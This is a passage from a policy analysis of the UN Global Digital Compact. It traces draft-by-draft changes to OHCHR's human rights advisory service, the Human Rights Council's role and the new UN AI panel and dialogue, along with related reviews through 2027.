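The Compact still covers police cameras, border checks and welfare systems. Whether it covers counter-terrorism is less clear. In remarks to the Security Council reproduced in CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres treated military AI and AI for counter-terrorism as separate matters, each needing its own international rules. That suggests a civilian agency's surveillance of suspected terrorists is not military merely because it concerns security. But the text does not define the military domain, so if the army runs the cameras, or the police use software built for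 soldiers, a government could argue that the Compact does not apply, though human rights law would still bind that government.

### The case for softer wording

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation counted more than ten states that broke the silence procedure on the Compact, but it is unclear from that count or the drafts which of them wanted softer wording on AI or surveillance.

In resolution 78/265, states gave some general reasons for flexible rules. They described AI governance as an evolving area that needed further discussion, and wanted approaches that suited the different needs and capacities of developed and developing countries. They also wanted measures that address AI risks to promote innovation as well. These points help explain why a global text might avoid naming technologies, since a list agreed in 2024 could soon be out of date and some governments lack the staff to enforce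 it.

In 2021, OHCHR argued that because risks take time to assess, states should suspend high-risk uses in the meantime. That year, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) also urged the Human Rights Council to support a global moratorium on private surveillance technology and a ban on technologies that cannot comply with human rights law.

In Resolution 78/265, states qualified the detailed recommendations with phrases such as "where appropriate" and references to national priorities, but did not qualify the call on governments to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. They could have done the same in the Compact, which weakens the argument from national differences. Some in industry also objected to the softer text. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the watering down of language on shutdowns and human rights "regrettable".

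### Bans in law by 2026

The European Union has enacted several such bans. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited social scoring, the first of OHCHR's two examples from 2021. It also prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police who rely on an exception need a national law that allows it and, except in urgent cases, prior approval from a court or independent authority. These limits on police use resemble the serious-crime clause in OHCHR's privacy chapter more than the moratorium in its AI chapter.

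The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, less than three weeks before states adopted the Compact. The treaty requires its parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights. Its text therefore includes both of OHCHR's measures, although it does not require parties to impose either.

Neither instrument applies worldwide. GICJ reported that in June 2026 Irene Khan, the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, was still warning the Human Rights Council about the rapid expansion of AI and digital surveillance.

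## The advisory service and the UN's new AI bodies

Because the Compact bans nothing, each government has to work out for itself which uses of AI are allowed under human rights law. Many lack the staff to do so. In his policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, May 2023), Guterres wrote that public institutions in most countries were ill-equipped to assess or respond to digital challenges. He proposed that OHCHR run an advisory service to help, which the Compact mentions in paragraph 24.

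### What the service is for

Suppose an interior ministry is drafting a law on face-recognition cameras in public squares. Its lawyers know criminal procedure, but nobody there has had to decide how many false matches to accept. The ministry could send the draft to OHCHR. Its staff might point out that the bill doesn't limit who can go on the watchlist, suggest better wording and explain how courts elsewhere have ruled on similar laws. The company selling the software, or a campaign group opposing it, could also ask for help.

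The ministry doesn't have to ask for the advice or follow it. A government that wants the cameras so it can record who attends opposition rallies probably won't ask. The service can therefore help governments that want to comply and don't know how, but it has no power over the others.

ICT4Peace, a group that works on technology and international security, thought the zero draft neglected accountability. It objected that the draft combined appeals to states with new non-governmental bodies, including the advisory service. The group asked for a mechanism to hold states to account for their digital conduct. Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet*, and counted the service among the draft's useful proposals for UN guidance in a field with fragmented rules. Both views are reasonable, since an advisory service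 could help improve laws but could not enforce them.

### Where the idea came from

OHCHR may have left the service out of its April 2023 submission because there was no earlier commitment to one that it could restate. The "digital human rights advisory mechanism" in Guterres's brief would have given practical guidance, showcased good practice, and brought governments and others together to work out coherent responses to legislative and regulatory problems. Of these tasks, the zero draft kept only the guidance.

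OHCHR took up the idea in its 2024 mapping report, A/HRC/56/45, which the Human Rights Council had requested in resolution 53/29. According to the summary reprinted in WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025), the report maps work and recommendations on new technologies, including AI, by the Council, its independent experts, OHCHR and the committees that monitor human rights treaties. It also identifies gaps and suggests how to fill them.

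The mapping exercise gives a good reason for an advisory service, because a small ministry is unlikely to find, read and reconcile recommendations from four sets of UN bodies before it buys software.

Scott Campbell, a senior human rights officer at OHCHR, presented the report to the Council at the start of July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). By then the co-facilitators had issued rev. 2 of the Compact, in which the service had lost most of its political backing.

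### Paragraph 24, draft by draft

| Text | What states do | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft (22) | Ask the Secretary-General for a proposal to establish the service | Not specified |
| Rev. 1 (24) | "Support" his call for a service within OHCHR | Voluntary resources |
| Rev. 2 (24) | "Take note of" OHCHR's efforts, including establishing the service | Existing resources |
| Rev. 3 (24) | "Acknowledge" OHCHR's efforts through an advisory service | Existing and voluntary resources |
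| Adopted text (24) | "Acknowledge" the efforts, "within existing mandate" | Voluntary resources |

The service would have been most secure under the United Nations zero draft. The Secretary-General would have submitted a proposal to the General Assembly at its 79th session (September 2024 to September 2025). The Assembly could have rejected the proposal, but approval would have given the service its own mandate and a claim on the regular budget, to which all member states must contribute.

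In rev. 1, states supported the advisory service more strongly and placed it inside OHCHR, but they removed the request for a proposal and limited funding to donations. These changes left OHCHR worse off overall, because the service needed money for staff more than it needed political support.

Political support for the service was weakest in Rev. 2, which used the phrase "takes note of". A 2001 General Assembly decision defines this as a neutral term that expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Under the draft, OHCHR was also expected to set up the service "within existing resources", so the Office would have had to move staff from other work.

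Rev. 3 used a slightly more favourable verb, "acknowledge", and allowed donations again. But it dropped the formal name, "UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service", and the word "establishment". States were now describing something OHCHR was already doing, which required no decision from them.

The adopted wording replaced "existing and voluntary resources" with "within existing mandate and with voluntary resources". The mandate clause may make little difference to advice for governments, because Resolution 48/141, which created the post of High Commissioner in 1993, already makes the High Commissioner responsible for providing advisory services at a state's request. The resolution has no similar provision for companies, which every draft listed among the service's clients, so a government that disliked OHCHR's work with them could cite the mandate clause against it.

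The funding clause matters more because donors can stop giving, or pay only for the topics that interest them. If a few Western governments cover most of the cost, other states may doubt that the advice is impartial.

In the zero draft of April 2024, states asked the Secretary-General for proposals to establish both the human rights advisory service and an office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate work on digital technology. The request for the service was dropped within six weeks, while the request for the office was still there in rev. 3. By December 2025, the Assembly could note that the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies existed.

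### OHCHR and the Human Rights Council in the follow-up

The negotiators also narrowed OHCHR's part in carrying out the Compact. In rev. 1, states recognised its role in helping everyone implement the Compact's commitments "in ways that protect and promote human rights". That covered all the commitments, so OHCHR could have advised on a digital identity scheme or a transfer of technology. Rev. 2 limited this role to commitments related to human rights. Rev. 3 replaced the separate paragraph on OHCHR with a sentence acknowledging its "support", within a longer paragraph on UN agencies that became paragraph 69 of the adopted text.

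A government could therefore argue that connectivity and public infrastructure, where the Compact has no detailed human rights commitments, fall outside OHCHR's role in the follow-up.

The Human Rights Council also lost a task. From the zero draft to rev. 2, states recognised its role in "tracking progress" towards an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space. Rev. 3 changed this role to "fostering" such a space "within its existing mandate", and the adopted paragraph 73 does not restore the tracking role. In rev. 3, the Economic and Social Council and the High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development would still review progress on digital divides, so that text named reviewers for the development goals but none for the human rights goals.

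On 9 July 2024, two days before rev. 3 came out, diplomats in Geneva were discussing whether the Human Rights Council should do more about AI. In their outline for the meeting, the Council's co-facilitators (2024) asked what the Council and its experts were already doing on new technologies and "what more does it need to do?" They listed OHCHR's mapping report among the documents for discussion.

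The Council can still examine how states use AI, because its existing mandate is broad. In its Universal Periodic Review, for example, governments question each other about their human rights records every few years, and they can ask about police cameras or welfare algorithms. The lost phrase would have given the Council a reason to do this systematically and to measure states against the Compact.

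### The case for and against the narrower role

In July 2024, ECNL and its allies warned that OHCHR's work would go unused without a proper function in the Compact. The adopted text only partly addresses this concern, since it mentions the advisory service but gives OHCHR no means to run it.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation counted the advisory service among the parts of OHCHR's role that were weakened in the negotiations. Peter Micek of Access Now was more favourable in an interview with CIVICUS. He regarded the mention of the service as an innovation, but noted that it depends on voluntary funding. His view is also fair, because fundraisers can cite paragraph 24 to donors even if it guarantees nothing.

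Among governments, the United Kingdom spoke up for the service in September 2024, while Russia objected to the Compact's provisions on OHCHR.

There are reasonable arguments for the narrower role. OHCHR could already advise states on request, so a new mandate might have duplicated an old one, and governments that fund the UN have reason to be wary of open-ended services. States could also use a modest pilot to find out whether anyone wanted the advice before paying for a permanent team. These arguments support the funding limits better than the change to the Human Rights Council's role, because that role would have cost little.

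### What OHCHR has done since

The UN reports progress on this work on its *Objective 3.2* page, which covers this part of the Compact. In January 2026, the page listed one milestone as complete, a side event on how the service could support the Compact. OHCHR held the event with the United Kingdom and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online.

Under the second milestone, which was still in progress, OHCHR planned to expand pilot advice on "a narrow range" of topics in 2025, on request, and aimed for a broader expansion in 2026. The expansion was "subject to available resources", and the tasks included preparing fundraising materials.

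More than a year after states adopted the Compact, the service was a pilot for which OHCHR was looking for donors. The page does not list the topics, the governments that asked for help or the sums raised, and it gives no example of a law or purchase that the service changed. Some of this secrecy may be unavoidable, since a ministry might not ask for advice if it expected OHCHR to publish the faults in its draft. But OHCHR could publish cases without naming the country, and donors and critics cannot tell whether the service works until it publishes some.

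### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

States made a much firmer commitment to the Compact's two new AI bodies, although OHCHR had requested neither. In paragraph 56, they commit to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and to begin a global dialogue on AI governance. Paragraph 57 sets up a process for agreeing the terms of both, which the General Assembly would then adopt.

Guterres had suggested in his 2023 brief a single high-level advisory body in which officials, companies, academics and campaigners would consider how to align AI rules with each other and with human rights. The zero draft split the work between scientists, who would assess the evidence, and a policy dialogue.

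The panel's proposed role shrank during the talks. Under the zero draft, it would have issued reports every six months and given early warning of dangers where necessary. Rev. 1 removed the early warnings and the timetable, rev. 2 provided for annual reports, and rev. 3 specified no reports, leaving such details for later.

Later drafts dropped human rights from the description of the dialogue. In the zero draft, participants were to promote safety standards compatible with human rights law. Rev. 1 replaced the dialogue with a contact group of government experts, but still called for good practices that complied with that law. Rev. 2 brought back the dialogue to build "shared understandings" and identify best practices on AI governance, but its description did not mention human rights, and rev. 3 did not restore the reference. The dialogue still operates under a Compact whose general principles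 include human rights law, but its own description no longer requires anyone to put human rights on the agenda.

The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The summary may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, over US objections. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. It also restored human rights as a topic for the dialogue.

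The panel could produce evidence that OHCHR needs. If it found, for instance, that face-recognition systems in several countries made far more errors with some ethnic groups, OHCHR could use the finding when advising a ministry. But whether those errors amount to unlawful discrimination is a legal question, which a scientific panel that may not prescribe policy is poorly placed to answer. Resolution 79/325 also excludes UN employees from the panel, so OHCHR's own specialists cannot serve on it.

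The dialogue is therefore the more natural place for OHCHR's arguments. The Office published its report on due diligence for AI on 18 June 2026, shortly before the date set for the Geneva meeting. The report builds on the earlier mapping work, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). This gave delegates a recent UN text on the subject, but the dialogue cannot require them to act on it.

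### The December 2025 summit review

States returned to many of the same questions in December 2025, when they reviewed the World Summit on the Information Society. That summit, held in 2003 and 2005, set the UN's earlier goals for digital development. The results of the review are in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025, resolution 80/173).

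OHCHR had sent edits to the first draft. Its marked-up text, *Zero Draft* (2025), states that digital technologies contribute to social inclusion "when used and regulated in line with international human rights law" and may otherwise lead to exclusion and discrimination. The adopted paragraph on social benefits omits that condition and mentions human rights only as one of several areas where technology's effects have raised concerns.

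The resolution mentions OHCHR only briefly. States "note" its ongoing efforts to provide expert advice and practical guidance on human rights and technology. This verb is weaker than the Compact's "acknowledge", and the sentence omits the advisory service. It also omits the Compact's restrictions to OHCHR's existing mandate and voluntary funding, but it provides no funds. Elsewhere, states recall that OHCHR helps to facilitate and assess the summit's "action lines", the themes under which UN agencies organise the follow-up.

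The resolution is better on substance. In it, states repeated the Compact's commitment to safeguards that include due diligence, oversight and remedy. They also called on governments to provide legal redress and to use surveillance technologies only in accordance with human rights law, "including the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality". The Compact's provision on surveillance includes none of these three principles. States accepted them fifteen months later in another non-binding text, which makes it harder to argue that they could not have agreed on such wording in 2024.

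### The Compact's own review in 2027

The zero draft called for a high-level review of the Compact every two years, beginning in the General Assembly's 80th session, at which states would negotiate a declaration on progress. Rev. 1 postponed the first review to the 81st session and dropped the two-year cycle. Rev. 2 postponed it again, to the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Paragraph 74 of the adopted Compact keeps that date.

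The UN General Assembly confirmed the plan in resolution 80/173. States will work from a progress report by the Secretary-General, with contributions from all relevant stakeholders and from several named groups, such as the Internet Governance Forum. Neither OHCHR nor the Human Rights Council is among the named groups. OHCHR may be able to influence the review earlier, because in rev. 3 states asked the Secretary-General to prepare his report during the 81st session, which began in September 2026, and to draw on the work of relevant UN bodies.
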